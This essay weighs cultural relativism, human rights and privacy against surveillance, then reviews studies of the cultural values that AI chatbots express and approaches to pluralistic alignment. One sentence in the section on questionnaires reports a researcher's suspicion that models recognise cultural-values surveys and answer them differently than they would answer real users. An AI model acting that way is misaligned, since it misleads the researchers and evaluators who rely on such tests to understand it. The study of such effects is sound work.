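The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied to the politicians in a 1997 lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values*. He argued that no distinctive set of values could be common to all of Asia, where about 60 per cent of the world's people live. Lee might answer that he was mostly talking about East Asia, and in the interview he denied that there was a single Asian model. But Sen thought that even East Asia was too varied to have one set of values, and that Confucius's views were more complicated than the politicians suggested. When a disciple asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius told him to tell the ruler the truth even if it gave offence.

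Sen also found defenders of tolerance in other parts of Asia. In edicts carved in the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka asked people to respect one another's sects. Akbar, a Muslim who ruled much of India in the 1590s, protected religious freedom while the Inquisition was still trying heretics in Europe. Plato and Augustine cared about order and discipline at least as much as Confucius did. Sen thinks people see liberty as Western because they read modern ideas back into the Western past but not into Asia's.

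His second objection was that politicians are not the only people entitled to interpret a culture, since the dissidents whom a government imprisons are also Asian. Just before the governments met in Bangkok, more than a hundred non-governmental organisations from the region met there. They declared that human rights are universal and that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate them, including women's rights. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, answered Lee in the same magazine. He cited the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who held that people may overthrow a ruler who fails them.

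Lee's defenders can reply that Akbar's subjects enjoyed tolerance because he chose to grant it, and he could have taken it away, so his reign is poor evidence that Indians had a tradition of rights against the state. They can also reply that finding tolerance in an old text does not show how much weight people give it now. This is fair, but it applies equally to politicians who quote Confucius in favour of obedience.

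They can also drop the claim about Asia and make one about Singapore alone. Sen's point about Asia's size and diversity would no longer apply. Singaporeans also disagree among themselves, but a large majority might still favour urine tests, and a democrat would have to take that seriously.

Finally, they can apply the second objection to activists, since it is unclear why activists should speak for a culture if ministers do not. Nobody elected the organisations in Bangkok, and some depended on foreign donors. Sen's best answer is that this uncertainty is a reason to let people speak for themselves. A government that says "our people prefer order to privacy" is making a claim about what its people think, and punishing those who disagree destroys the evidence for that claim. Even if open debate is the very Western value in dispute, the government made public opinion relevant when it appealed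 to what its people value. A government that defended its cameras only by saying that they save lives would avoid this problem, but it would have to support that claim.

"Asian values" went out of fashion after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which damaged the economies that politicians had offered as proof that these values worked. But the crisis didn't refute the politicians, because a country's economic performance is weak evidence of whether it is right to put the community first.

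### Agreeing for different reasons

The American political theorist Michael Walzer begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989, some with signs that said "Truth" and others with signs that said "Justice". Walzer knew at once what they meant and would have marched with them, although he and the marchers might have disagreed about how to run a health service. He calls the detailed morality that each society has developed "thick", and the small part that people recognise in one another's moralities "thin". The thin part includes prohibitions on murder, torture and tyranny. Walzer thinks people start with a thick morality and discover what they have in common when they meet strangers or face a crisis, rather than starting with the thin part and adding local customs later.

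A person in Texas would probably understand at once if marchers in Jinan carried signs saying "Stop spying on us", and she could support them against a police force that used cameras to hunt its critics. But she would not know whether the marchers also wanted the city to stop fining jaywalkers, and thin morality would not help her judge the fines. It is enough to condemn outrageous uses of cameras, but most arguments about cameras concern less extreme uses.

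The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor looked for agreement on more detailed norms. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, an essay from the late 1990s, he separates a norm of conduct from the philosophy that justifies it and the legal form that enforces it. People could agree on the norm without agreeing on the other two. He gives the example of reforming Buddhists in Thailand, who supported democracy and human rights because of the Buddhist commitment to non-violence rather than a belief in the dignity of an autonomous self. Hongladarom similarly defends privacy without assuming a lasting self. A Kantian and a Buddhist could both tell the developers of an AI assistant not to let it read private messages, the Kantian because reading them shows disrespect and the Buddhist because it feeds greed and delusion.

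However, people's reasons for accepting a rule can affect how they judge particular cases. Different reasons led to different answers about the father who secretly read his daughter's medical record and did only good with it. Two people can agree on a rule for years and discover that they disagree when a new case arises. AI produces many such cases because it allows people to do things that those who wrote the rule never considered. Taylor thought that an agreement would be fragile unless each side went on to learn why the other accepted it.

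Joseph Chan, a political philosopher from Hong Kong, shows how a Confucian could come to accept rights. Confucians reasonably worry that a son who tells his father "I have a right to my own letters" is already treating him as an opponent. Chan agrees that people in a good relationship should act from care and not think about what they can claim. But when a relationship fails, the weaker person needs protection. He therefore treats rights as a fallback that matters a great deal when care is missing, even if rights are not what makes human beings valuable. He would also keep the list of human rights short and concentrate on civil and political rights, since governments can do the most damage when they stop caring about their people.

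On this view, the daughter with the lump does not need to mention her rights as long as her father is considerate. If he starts reading her messages to control whom she marries, she needs a right to stop him, and her AI assistant should recognise that right.

Rights that people fall back on when a relationship fails protect privacy less well than most other interests, because privacy violations can go unnoticed. A woman whose husband beats her knows that the relationship has failed, but a woman whose father secretly reads her messages may never find out that she needs to use her right. A Confucian who accepts Chan's argument therefore has a reason to require some protections while the relationship seems healthy, such as telling people when someone has opened their records. These protections would make the household somewhat less like the trusting family that Confucians admire.

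### Human rights, or an excuse?

Many writers on AI would rather start from human rights, which they think governments have already agreed on, than wait for philosophers to find common ground. Chatham House (2023), a London policy institute, recommends human rights as the baseline for governing AI. It cites a high level of international consensus and seventy years of experience in applying these norms, and praises the tests of necessity and proportionality that come with them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights contains both sides of the dispute at the crossing. Article 12 forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence. Article 29 says that everyone has duties to the community and allows limits on rights for public order and the general welfare in a democratic society.

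The Declaration is also less Western than its critics suggest. The Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang was one of its principal drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings" in its first article. One of the best-known objections at the time came from the United States. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in 1947 the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values are better than another's.

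But agreement on a declaration can be shallow. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, warns against replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration, since countries agree on it only in terms so general that they could agree on ethical principles too. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the binding treaty that protects privacy, has less support in the places where it would matter most for this dispute. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Singapore has not signed it. The Declaration also rests on the concept of dignity, which cultures interpret differently, as Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) note in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*. People have appealed to dignity both to support and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

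Pak-Hang Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses*, criticises both sides. He describes two ways people with bad intentions can use culture to ignore an ethical demand. They can say the local culture lacks a value such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting value, such as a belief that state intervention is good.

The first excuse is usually easy to expose. For example, Chinese people hide their salaries from colleagues, and their legislature passed a law to protect personal information, so it is wrong to say that they have no concept of privacy. The second is harder to dismiss, because values do conflict and a society may really give more weight to safety. One useful test is whether the people who cite a cultural value also accept it when it is inconvenient. Confucius thought that a son should cover for a father who had stolen a sheep. A police force that cites Confucian respect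 for the family to defend surveillance, but expects sons to inform on their fathers, is applying the tradition selectively.

Pak-Hang Wong thinks that supporters of human rights in AI have mostly ignored culture, although human rights theorists have discussed it for decades. He does not conclude that culture is only an excuse. He argues that without an account of when culture should make a difference, a human rights approach to AI is philosophically incomplete and may not be easy to apply outside the West. Human rights law offers part of such an account because it recognises a right to take part in cultural life. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) brings this right into the debate about AI. Individuals and communities can claim it against their own government, so a minister can't assume that he alone represents the culture.

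Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic about cooperation between East Asia and the West. They argue that misunderstanding hinders cooperation more, relative to deep disagreement, than people often suppose. One of their examples is foreign reports of a single social credit score for every Chinese citizen. Another is the translation of a 2017 Chinese government plan. The original set the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030, but some English translators wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the industries of AI.

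These examples show that misunderstandings occur and can have serious effects, but not that they matter more than real disagreements, which would require measuring both. The traffic camera experiment is some evidence against that claim, because Chinese and Western respondents read the same descriptions and still disagreed. They may have imagined different police forces while reading, but that would be a difference in experience, not a mistranslation.

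Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also argue, independently of their claim about misunderstanding, that countries do not need common standards for every use of AI and can agree on practical rules while disagreeing about principles. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree on a sentence. One objection is that norms acceptable to everyone will have very little content. They answer that a norm with several independent justifications can be more robust, because it survives if people lose faith in one of them.

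They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement that countries reached without consensus on fundamental ethics. The example is less encouraging than they intend, because no country that has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. A treaty against secret facial recognition could likewise attract only countries that were not planning to use it.

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, wants to avoid both imposing Western norms and accepting whatever each culture does. He thinks people from different cultures should find a shared baseline through continuing dialogue, then interpret and apply it with some flexibility. Human rights could be part of this baseline, but he doesn't assume in advance that they are all of it. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, he also sees ethics as experimental, so diversity is useful because societies can learn from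 one another's attempts. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, goes further and argues that cultures create ethical values through their encounters. His evidence is the overlap among more than a hundred sets of AI principles. But he found this overlap partly by interpreting a list of keywords, and it would also appear if the people who wrote the principles had copied one another.

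Dialogue raises Sen's problem again, because someone has to choose who takes part. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recommends an institution that brings regional perspectives into global AI rules, and recognises that some people are at a disadvantage in international meetings. A regional seat could still go to a minister who ignores the views of his own country's minorities. Coeckelbergh contrasts individual privacy in Europe with collective harmony in East Asia, but Japanese respondents are about as individualist as Americans on many questionnaires. Negotiators who started from his contrast might give Japan an exception that few Japanese people want.

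Coeckelbergh thinks geopolitics is a bigger obstacle than culture. Nationalism, war and rivalry over AI leave little room for respectful listening. He therefore proposes a second route, based on Thomas Hobbes's argument that people accept a government because life without one is worse for everybody. States could agree on a few rules for AI out of self-interest, even if they never shared any values.

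### One rule: no secret identification of people in public

Suppose negotiators from many countries propose the rule "no secret identification of people in public". A city breaks the rule if it uses software to match a passerby's face to her name without notifying her at the time or giving her a way to find out later.

Most of these thinkers could accept the wording. Lee's defence of order gives little support to secrecy, since a man who has to give a urine sample knows that an officer is testing him, and cameras deter jaywalkers only if people know about them. Chinese and European law already require some public notice. A Buddhist and a Kantian could each support the rule for the reasons Taylor described. A relativist who thinks morality is whatever a society accepts could recommend the rule as a useful treaty, but he could not tell a government whose people accept secret identification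 that it is doing wrong.

The agreement would weaken once city officials asked what the rule covers. Software might recognise everyone in a square and store their names on a server that nobody looks at. This would not harm anyone if privacy only protects people from losing face, but it would if privacy protects them from the power of the state, because an official could open the file at any time. The negotiators could add a sentence about stored matches, but they would have to settle some of the disagreement that Taylor hoped to postpone.

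They would disagree more about exceptions. A city might want to identify people secretly to find a kidnapped child, catch pickpockets, or learn who attended a protest. Walzer's thin morality is enough to condemn police who secretly identify protesters in order to arrest them, since people almost everywhere recognise that as tyranny. It does not settle whether police may secretly identify pickpockets. David Wong could accept that one society permits such searches and another forbids them, provided that each rule helps people to live together. His condition about falsehoods would exclude a system that the public supports only because the government lies about how it uses the pictures. A government could meet that condition by publishing its policy, including that it will not announce individual searches.

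Human rights lawyers would ask whether each exception is necessary and proportionate. That test would probably rule out secret searches for jaywalkers but allow them for the child. For cases between these two, the result depends on the judge, as it did when courts in South Korea and Taiwan ruled on fingerprints.

People who cannot agree on how much privacy should count may still agree on how to decide. Sen's argument supports letting the people most likely to be identified, including minorities and critics of the government, challenge the system in public. Chan's supports telling a person afterwards that the police searched for her, so that she can complain if they abused her trust. Coeckelbergh would want people from different cultures to help write the rule and revise it as they learn how it works. His Hobbesian contract would protect the pedestrian less. Two governments might both gain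 if each stopped secretly identifying the other's diplomats, but neither gains from a promise about how the other treats its own citizens. Self-interested states would probably leave those citizens out of the contract unless the citizens had some power over the negotiators.

A procedure is not neutral between these views either. Requiring an independent judge to approve each secret search assumes that people should not simply trust the police, whereas Singapore's white paper favoured relying on honourable officials. A government that relies on them still needs a way to discover that an official is not honourable. The most obvious way is a complaint from the person he identified, but she can't complain about a search she never hears of.

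## Whose values do current AI models express?

Suppose a woman in Pune tells a chatbot that her husband and both their families want her to give up her job. The chatbot has to answer, and most of the answers it could give favour either relationship or autonomy. Here, a model "expresses" a value if its answers favour that value, whether or not the model itself values anything. Researchers have two main ways to find out which values a model expresses.

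### Asking for opinions and asking for advice

The simpler method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. A researcher might ask it many times how important religion is in life, then compare its average answer with the averages for India and Germany. People and models answer the same question, so the comparison is direct. But some questions make little sense for a model, such as how much time for personal life it would want in an ideal job. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, also suspects that models can recognize a questionnaire about cultural values and answer it differently than they would answer a user.

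The other method is to describe a personal dilemma, ask the model "What should I do?" and score its advice. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but someone has to judge how individualist the advice is. The scores also have no obvious human benchmark, because surveys don't ask people in India, for example, to write advice for strangers.

The two methods can give different results for the same model. Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who studies Indonesia, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the Indonesian word *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame". Anthropologists describe it as more social, an awareness of one's place among other people that a person might feel when speaking out of turn in front of elders. In The Jakarta Post in April 2026, Barkin wrote that the models mentioned this social side when he asked them to define the word. When he used it in a scenario instead,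 all three treated it as a private emotion, and one recommended self-reflection and building confidence. A questionnaire about Indonesian culture would probably have missed this.

The University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, summarises his journal article, *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI*, as showing that AI misinterpreted *malu* as simple personal embarrassment. The summary omits the more interesting finding that the models had information about the word's social meaning but didn't use it. In the newspaper, Barkin does not report how many questions he asked or how he compared the answers, so his tests are better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

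### Are the default answers American?

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models the 2013 version of Hofstede's survey, which has 24 questions and produces scores on six dimensions, including individualism. They ran the survey 50 times on each model with no country mentioned, then 50 times for each of six countries, with an instruction naming the culture the model should reflect. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the differences between the model's scores and the country's scores on the six dimensions.

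With no country mentioned, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, was the closest, at 52 points, or about nine per dimension. GPT-5 was next at 87. But GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries.

Llama's match with Iran more likely comes from the crudeness of the total distance measure than from anyone at Meta giving it Iranian values. The measure combines individualism with things like attitudes to moderation and to company rules, so two very different sets of answers can be equally far from the same country. The only countries compared were the United States, China, France, India, Iran and Japan, so a model that answered like an Australian might have looked American. Luther and Brown also adjusted each dimension to put its middle value at 50, so a model's distance from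 a country may depend partly on which other models they tested.

Telling the models which culture to reflect brought seven of the eight closer to the six countries overall. The models' combined distance fell by 22 per cent for India, 19 per cent for Japan and 17 per cent for China. For France it rose by 14 per cent, and every model that Luther and Brown told to reflect French culture ended up closer to the Americans than to the French. The models may rely on a rough pattern of "Western" answers that is mostly American. If so, some Europeans have the same complaint as Barkin's friend in Indonesia, who asked ChatGPT about a family dispute. It suggested that he could consider cutting off his relatives.

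### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, published the most detailed test of advice in April 2026. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage without emotional connection, a job abroad for an eldest child with ageing parents, and a manager who is making a mistake. For nine countries, he gave each model every dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, he used only English without such a sentence. This produced 840 responses.

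Two other AI models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored every response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted a benchmark for the user's country, which he took from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and converted to the same scale. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice is more individualist than people in that country are.

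His worked example is the wife whose husband wants her to stop working. If the judges' average for a model's advice to an Indian user is 3.9 and the benchmark is 2.08, the gap is 1.82. But 2.08 is India's average over all five survey questions he used. For the question he paired with this dilemma, India's score in his table is 1.00, which makes the gap 2.90. His overall results follow from the table, so the slip affects only the example.

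The gap averaged 0.76 points overall, with 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Jeripity Venkata concludes that all three models consistently give Western-style advice, most of all to Nigerians (a gap of 1.85) and Indians (0.82), with Japan the only exception (−0.43). The averages below, calculated from his published tables, are within 0.02 of the gaps he reports.

| User's country | Advice score | Survey benchmark | Gap |
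|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

India's gap is only the fifth largest, behind Russia, China, Brazil and Nigeria. More importantly, Americans have a gap of 0.65, not much smaller than India's. If the models gave everyone American advice, the American gap should be close to zero. Either the models are more individualist than Americans, or the judges' scale and the survey scale aren't comparable. Indian users also received by far the least individualist advice of any group, more than a point below Americans.

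Japan's advice score is almost the same as Mexico's and China's. Japan's gap is negative because its benchmark is so high, so the result is only as reliable as that benchmark.

### What the benchmark measured

Jeripity Venkata identifies his five survey questions by number, but in the World Values Survey's list (2023), four of those numbers belong to questions on different topics than the ones he describes.

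| Dilemmas | What the audit calls the question | What the question with that number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' choice of degree, manager's mistake, doctor's advice | Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
| Wife's career | Gender roles (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
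| Job abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives |
| Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event | Religion (Q6) | Importance of religion in life |

The figures for "divorce" suggest that he used answers to a question about greater respect for authority, rather than using the right answers and printing the wrong numbers. In Japan, 81 per cent of respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing (World Values Survey, 2023), while in Nigeria 91 per cent called it a good thing (World Values Survey, 2024). In the World Values Survey's United States interviews, 55 per cent said "good thing" and 12 per cent said "bad thing". If "good thing" counts as 1, "don't mind" as 2 and "bad thing" as 3, the average is 2.79 for Japan, 1.10 for Nigeria and 1.56 for the United States. Stretching the scale so that Nigeria is at 1 and Japan is at 5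 puts the United States at 2.10, the same as the audit's American figure for divorce.

So the benchmark for the two marriage dilemmas actually measures respect for authority. The calculation has a second problem. Jeripity Venkata says that he scaled each answer between the lowest and highest possible responses, and that a 5.00 means a country is at the ceiling. In fact, Japan gets 5.00 because it scores highest among the countries, although a fifth of its respondents did not choose "bad thing". Mexico also gets 5.00, for authority, although only 54 per cent of Mexicans in the World Values Survey said they had no confidence at all in their government.

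This makes the gap very hard to interpret. A score of 3.9 from the judges means that a piece of advice seemed fairly individualist, while a benchmark of 3.9 means that a country is about three-quarters of the way along a scale that runs from one country to another. Subtracting the benchmark from the judges' score doesn't measure how far a model is from local values, so the average gap of 0.76 shouldn't be read that way, however small its p-value.

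Correcting the question numbers would help only partly, because attitudes to divorce and religion are weak measures of collectivism. An atheist who approves of divorce can still be close to her family. China's benchmark on religion is 4.99, so the audit treats Chinese people as almost maximally individualist about hiding mental illness from the neighbours. The survey also asks whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent, and that question would have suited the dilemma about the eldest child much better. Jeripity Venkata had another model, GPT-4o, match the dilemmas to the questions independently, and it mostly agreed with him. But GPT-4o chose from the same five questions, which did not include the one about caring for a parent.

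There are separate reasons to doubt the judges' scores. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.575, so each accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. As Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, both judges are AI models trained in similar ways to the ones they judged. No people scored the advice. The judges saw the response and the user's country but not the dilemma. For some dilemmas, it also isn't clear which answer is collectivist. A man who reports a relative for harming strangers puts society ahead of his family, but Confucius thought a son should cover for his father and would have objected for the family's sake.

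### What the scores show without the benchmark

The advice scores can still be compared with one another. Adding the benchmarks back to the published gaps gives an average of about 4.3 for the wife's career and 4.2 for the arranged marriage, but only about 3.1 for challenging the manager. The audit reports a gap of −0.26 for the manager dilemma, the only one clearly below zero. The benchmark alone doesn't explain this, because the dilemmas about parents and doctors have the same benchmark and their gaps are positive. The models seem to be more cautious about challenging a manager than about challenging a husband.

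Jeripity Venkata suggests that models learned this deference from human resources guides and management forums. The models may instead be responding to the risk the user describes. She says that objecting openly could seriously damage her career, so even a thorough individualist might advise her to be careful.

The Japan result also looks more reasonable without the benchmark. Jeripity Venkata thinks the models learned an outdated stereotype of a group-oriented Japan. The models gave Japanese users advice about half a point less individualist than they gave Americans. Oyserman and colleagues found only a small difference in individualism between people in the two countries and almost none in collectivism, which fits this explanation. But the models gave Mexican and Chinese users much the same advice as Japanese users, so they may treat all less Western countries alike.

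Stating a country usually changed the advice more than switching languages did. Advice on dilemmas written in Mandarin averaged 3.95 with no country stated and 3.50 with "I am from China". Adding the same sentence to an English prompt also gave 3.50. Spanish showed nearly the same pattern. Hindi was the exception: with no country stated, advice scored 3.15 in Hindi and 4.23 in English. Barkin cites research from the University of Oxford that models routinely reason in English and translate their output afterward. That would explain the small effect of Mandarin but not the large effect of Hindi. Jeripity Venkata used Google Translate for the prompts, and acknowledges that formal wording in a language like Hindi could make the replies more deferential.

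When both versions stated the country, Claude was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, Gemini was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference. The Claude and Gemini differences are small, and because three models were tested, p-values of 0.017 and 0.034 are not strong evidence that these differences are real.

The Nigerian prompts happen to show whether knowing the user's country influenced the judges. Because the local language there was English, the version that named no country was identical to the American one. The judges knew which user was supposed to be Nigerian but gave the two sets of replies similar scores, 4.17 and 4.23, so knowing the country seems to have influenced them very little. For a third of the "Nigerian" advice, the models therefore had no way to tell that the user was Nigerian. When the user mentioned Nigeria,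 the score fell to about 3.8.

According to *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2024), it was still uncertain whether a model that identified a user's nationality would give her advice suited to her country's values. Models clearly do change their advice, but even a change in the expected direction may not be what she wants. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for cultural knowledge more generally. Models often gave English-centred answers in other languages, but stating the cultural context made their answers significantly more local.

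Factual questions can test for the same habit without a benchmark for values. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues wrote 2,156 questions in 12 languages about things that vary by place, such as laws and measurements, without specifying the place. If a model answers a question in Spanish with a law from Texas, the answer shows which country the model defaults to, and researchers don't have to judge how individualist the answer is.

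### Do Chinese models express Chinese values?

AI developers do not necessarily pass on their own country's values to their models. In Luther and Brown's test of eight models, the two from the Chinese company DeepSeek had the scores furthest from China's, differing by an average of more than 40 points per dimension. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to reflect Chinese culture reduced its total distance from China from 314 to 189, which is still large.

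Other comparisons do find a difference in the expected direction. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 benchmark by Jivan and colleagues in which American-trained models were less collectivist than Chinese-trained ones. Barkin writes that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen tend to advise silence or indirect phrasing in a disagreement at work, while Western models recommend correcting the colleague directly but in private. The audit slightly weakens this contrast, because its three American models also advised caution. However, its dilemma involved a manager rather than a colleague, and neither researcher put the same dilemma to both groups of models.

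*AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with ErnieBot, a Chinese model, and examined whether people do better creative work with a model that matches their culture. Comparing one model from each country can show that the two differ, but the difference could be due to their companies, data or training methods rather than their countries.

Country of origin looks less important in a larger sample. The investor Tunguz (2026) summarises a test in which *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey. Most fell on the side of the survey's map that represents self-expression and individualism rather than collective basic needs. Google's Gemini was close to Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was nearly identical to DeepSeek R1, but DeepSeek R1 was far from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Tunguz concludes that choices about training and alignment predict a model's values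 better than its lab of origin does. This is a second-hand account, and questionnaire results may not hold for advice. Still, if two models from one Chinese company can differ more than a Chinese and an American model do, country of origin is a poor guide to what a model will tell a user about her parents.

### Text, raters and written principles

Most explanations begin with the training text. Barkin notes that nearly 90 per cent of the text for Llama 2 was in English, and that only about 5 per cent of the data for Llama 3 was non-English. Jeripity Venkata adds that self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts are heavily individualist. Two other possible causes come later in training. Companies pay people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answers the raters prefer. Raters from individualist societies may prefer advice that tells users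 to decide for themselves. Some companies also train models on written principles. Anthropic calls its principles for Claude a constitution, and Jeripity Venkata thinks the document's emphasis on individual autonomy helps explain Claude's high score.

His results are poor evidence for that last explanation, because GPT-5.4, which OpenAI did not train on Anthropic's constitution, scored slightly higher than Claude. He attributes Gemini's lower score to Google's use of more than 200 languages in training. That is plausible, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a smaller and cheaper kind of model than GPT-5.4, and the companies' raters probably differed. Three models are too few to separate these possible causes.

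A model that gives less individualist advice when told the user is from China must have learned somewhere that such advice exists, so a complete lack of non-Western text can't explain why individualist advice is the default. The default could still come from English text, because there is so much more of it. It could also come from raters who rewarded individualist answers when the user's country was unknown.

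Differences between versions also suggest that the country where a company is based matters less than how it trains its models. GPT-4's values were closest to Iran's and GPT-5's to those of the United States, although OpenAI made both. Companies tend to change the training text, the raters and the principles at the same time, so these comparisons don't show which of the three mattered.

A better test would give one model the same dilemmas before and after the company trains it on ratings. If the model already recommends leaving the unhappy marriage before that training, that preference did not come from the raters. Researchers could then train one copy of the model with raters from Lagos and another with raters from Los Angeles, or train copies with different written principles, and keep everything else the same.

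This experiment could be done more cheaply with regional models. SEA-LION, for Southeast Asia, and Kan-LLaMA, for the Indian language Kannada, add local vocabulary and cultural material to an American model. Barkin believes that their core logic remains tied to the original training, but he describes no test of this in the newspaper. He could test it by giving SEA-LION and the model it is built on the same scenarios about *malu*, to see whether the added Indonesian text changes the advice.

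## How can AI be aligned when societies weigh values differently?

Developers who know which values a model expresses must still decide which values to aim for. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel argues that they should look for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair, rather than try to work out which morality is correct and train the model on it. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he thinks that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and that evidence and argument are unlikely to lead them all to agree. Even if somebody had found the correct morality, a company that built it into a powerful system would be imposing it on everyone who disagreed.

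Gabriel suggests several ways to find such principles. Existing moralities may already overlap, and he thinks human rights are the best candidate for what they share. Developers could also use Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. Someone who might turn out to be either the nurse or the stallholder would probably reject a camera policy that served one entirely at the other's expense. Finally, developers could combine people's actual views by adding up preferences or by voting. However, in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual views into a decision, Kenneth Arrow and others proved that any rule for consistently ranking options from individual rankings violates some condition that looks reasonable.

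Gabriel thinks that letting each country's own idea of justice govern the AI people use there works only up to a point. Some oppressive practices are popular, societies with decent principles can still come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide along borders as the internet has been.

Fairness also favors some moralities over others. Gabriel, like Rawls, starts from the belief that people are free and equal. An official who wants men to get a text message when their female relatives travel hasn't accepted that belief. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present beliefs, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. But if most societies now share a moral mistake, looking for values they have in common will preserve it.

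### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI serve people with different values, instead of fitting it to one average set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. If a city official asked a chatbot whether to install facial recognition cameras, the three forms would lead to quite different answers.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. The official would get the case for face recognition, the case for cameras that identify nobody, and the case for no cameras. Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example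 for safety. Without them, an answer can qualify through popular support alone. Chinese respondents in the traffic camera study accepted roadside shaming screens far more readily than Europeans did, so an answer in favor of the screens would probably count as reasonable in China, but perhaps not in Europe.

A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer chooses, such as Confucian ethics or the views of a particular country. The official could ask what a Confucian would advise, then what a Kantian would. Somebody still has to decide which perspectives are acceptable.

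A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does. If 60 per cent of the city's residents favour face recognition, the model recommends it 60 per cent of the time. This would be useful for predicting survey results but odd for giving advice, because two officials who ask the same question could get opposite recommendations by chance.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each form of pluralistic alignment needs its own evidence. To claim that a model can take up a perspective, researchers must show that its answers represent that perspective faithfully, not just that they changed. Models have given less individualist advice to users who mentioned China, but this shows only that their answers changed.

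Ordinary alignment training may make models' answers match a population's less closely. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after such training with people's answers to international survey questions, using a distance that is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution. For Google's Gemma, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese respondents and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans. The two groups were only about 0.26 apart, and every model in the comparison was further from both countries than the countries were from each other. So the training did not make these models resemble Americans, at least on this measure. Related studies found that trained models put nearly all their probability on a few answers, while people in any country give a wider range of answers.

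### Two communities and three camera policies

The choice between methods matters most when people have to live with the same decision. Suppose the city with the dangerous crossings has two communities, whose members score each of three policies out of 10.

| | No cameras | Anonymous cameras | Face-recognising cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community A (60% of residents) | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Community B (40% of residents) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
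| City average | 4.4 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

If the city averages everyone's scores, it will choose anonymous cameras, which score 7.0. Face recognition averages only 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8 because B dislikes it so much. It would still win a majority vote with 60 per cent, since a vote doesn't record how strongly people feel. The city could also give each community its favourite, with face recognition for A and no cameras for B, for an average score of 8.6. This is roughly what aligning AI separately for each country would do. It works best when the communities rarely meet, because a member of B who walks to work through A's streets will have her face scanned anyway.

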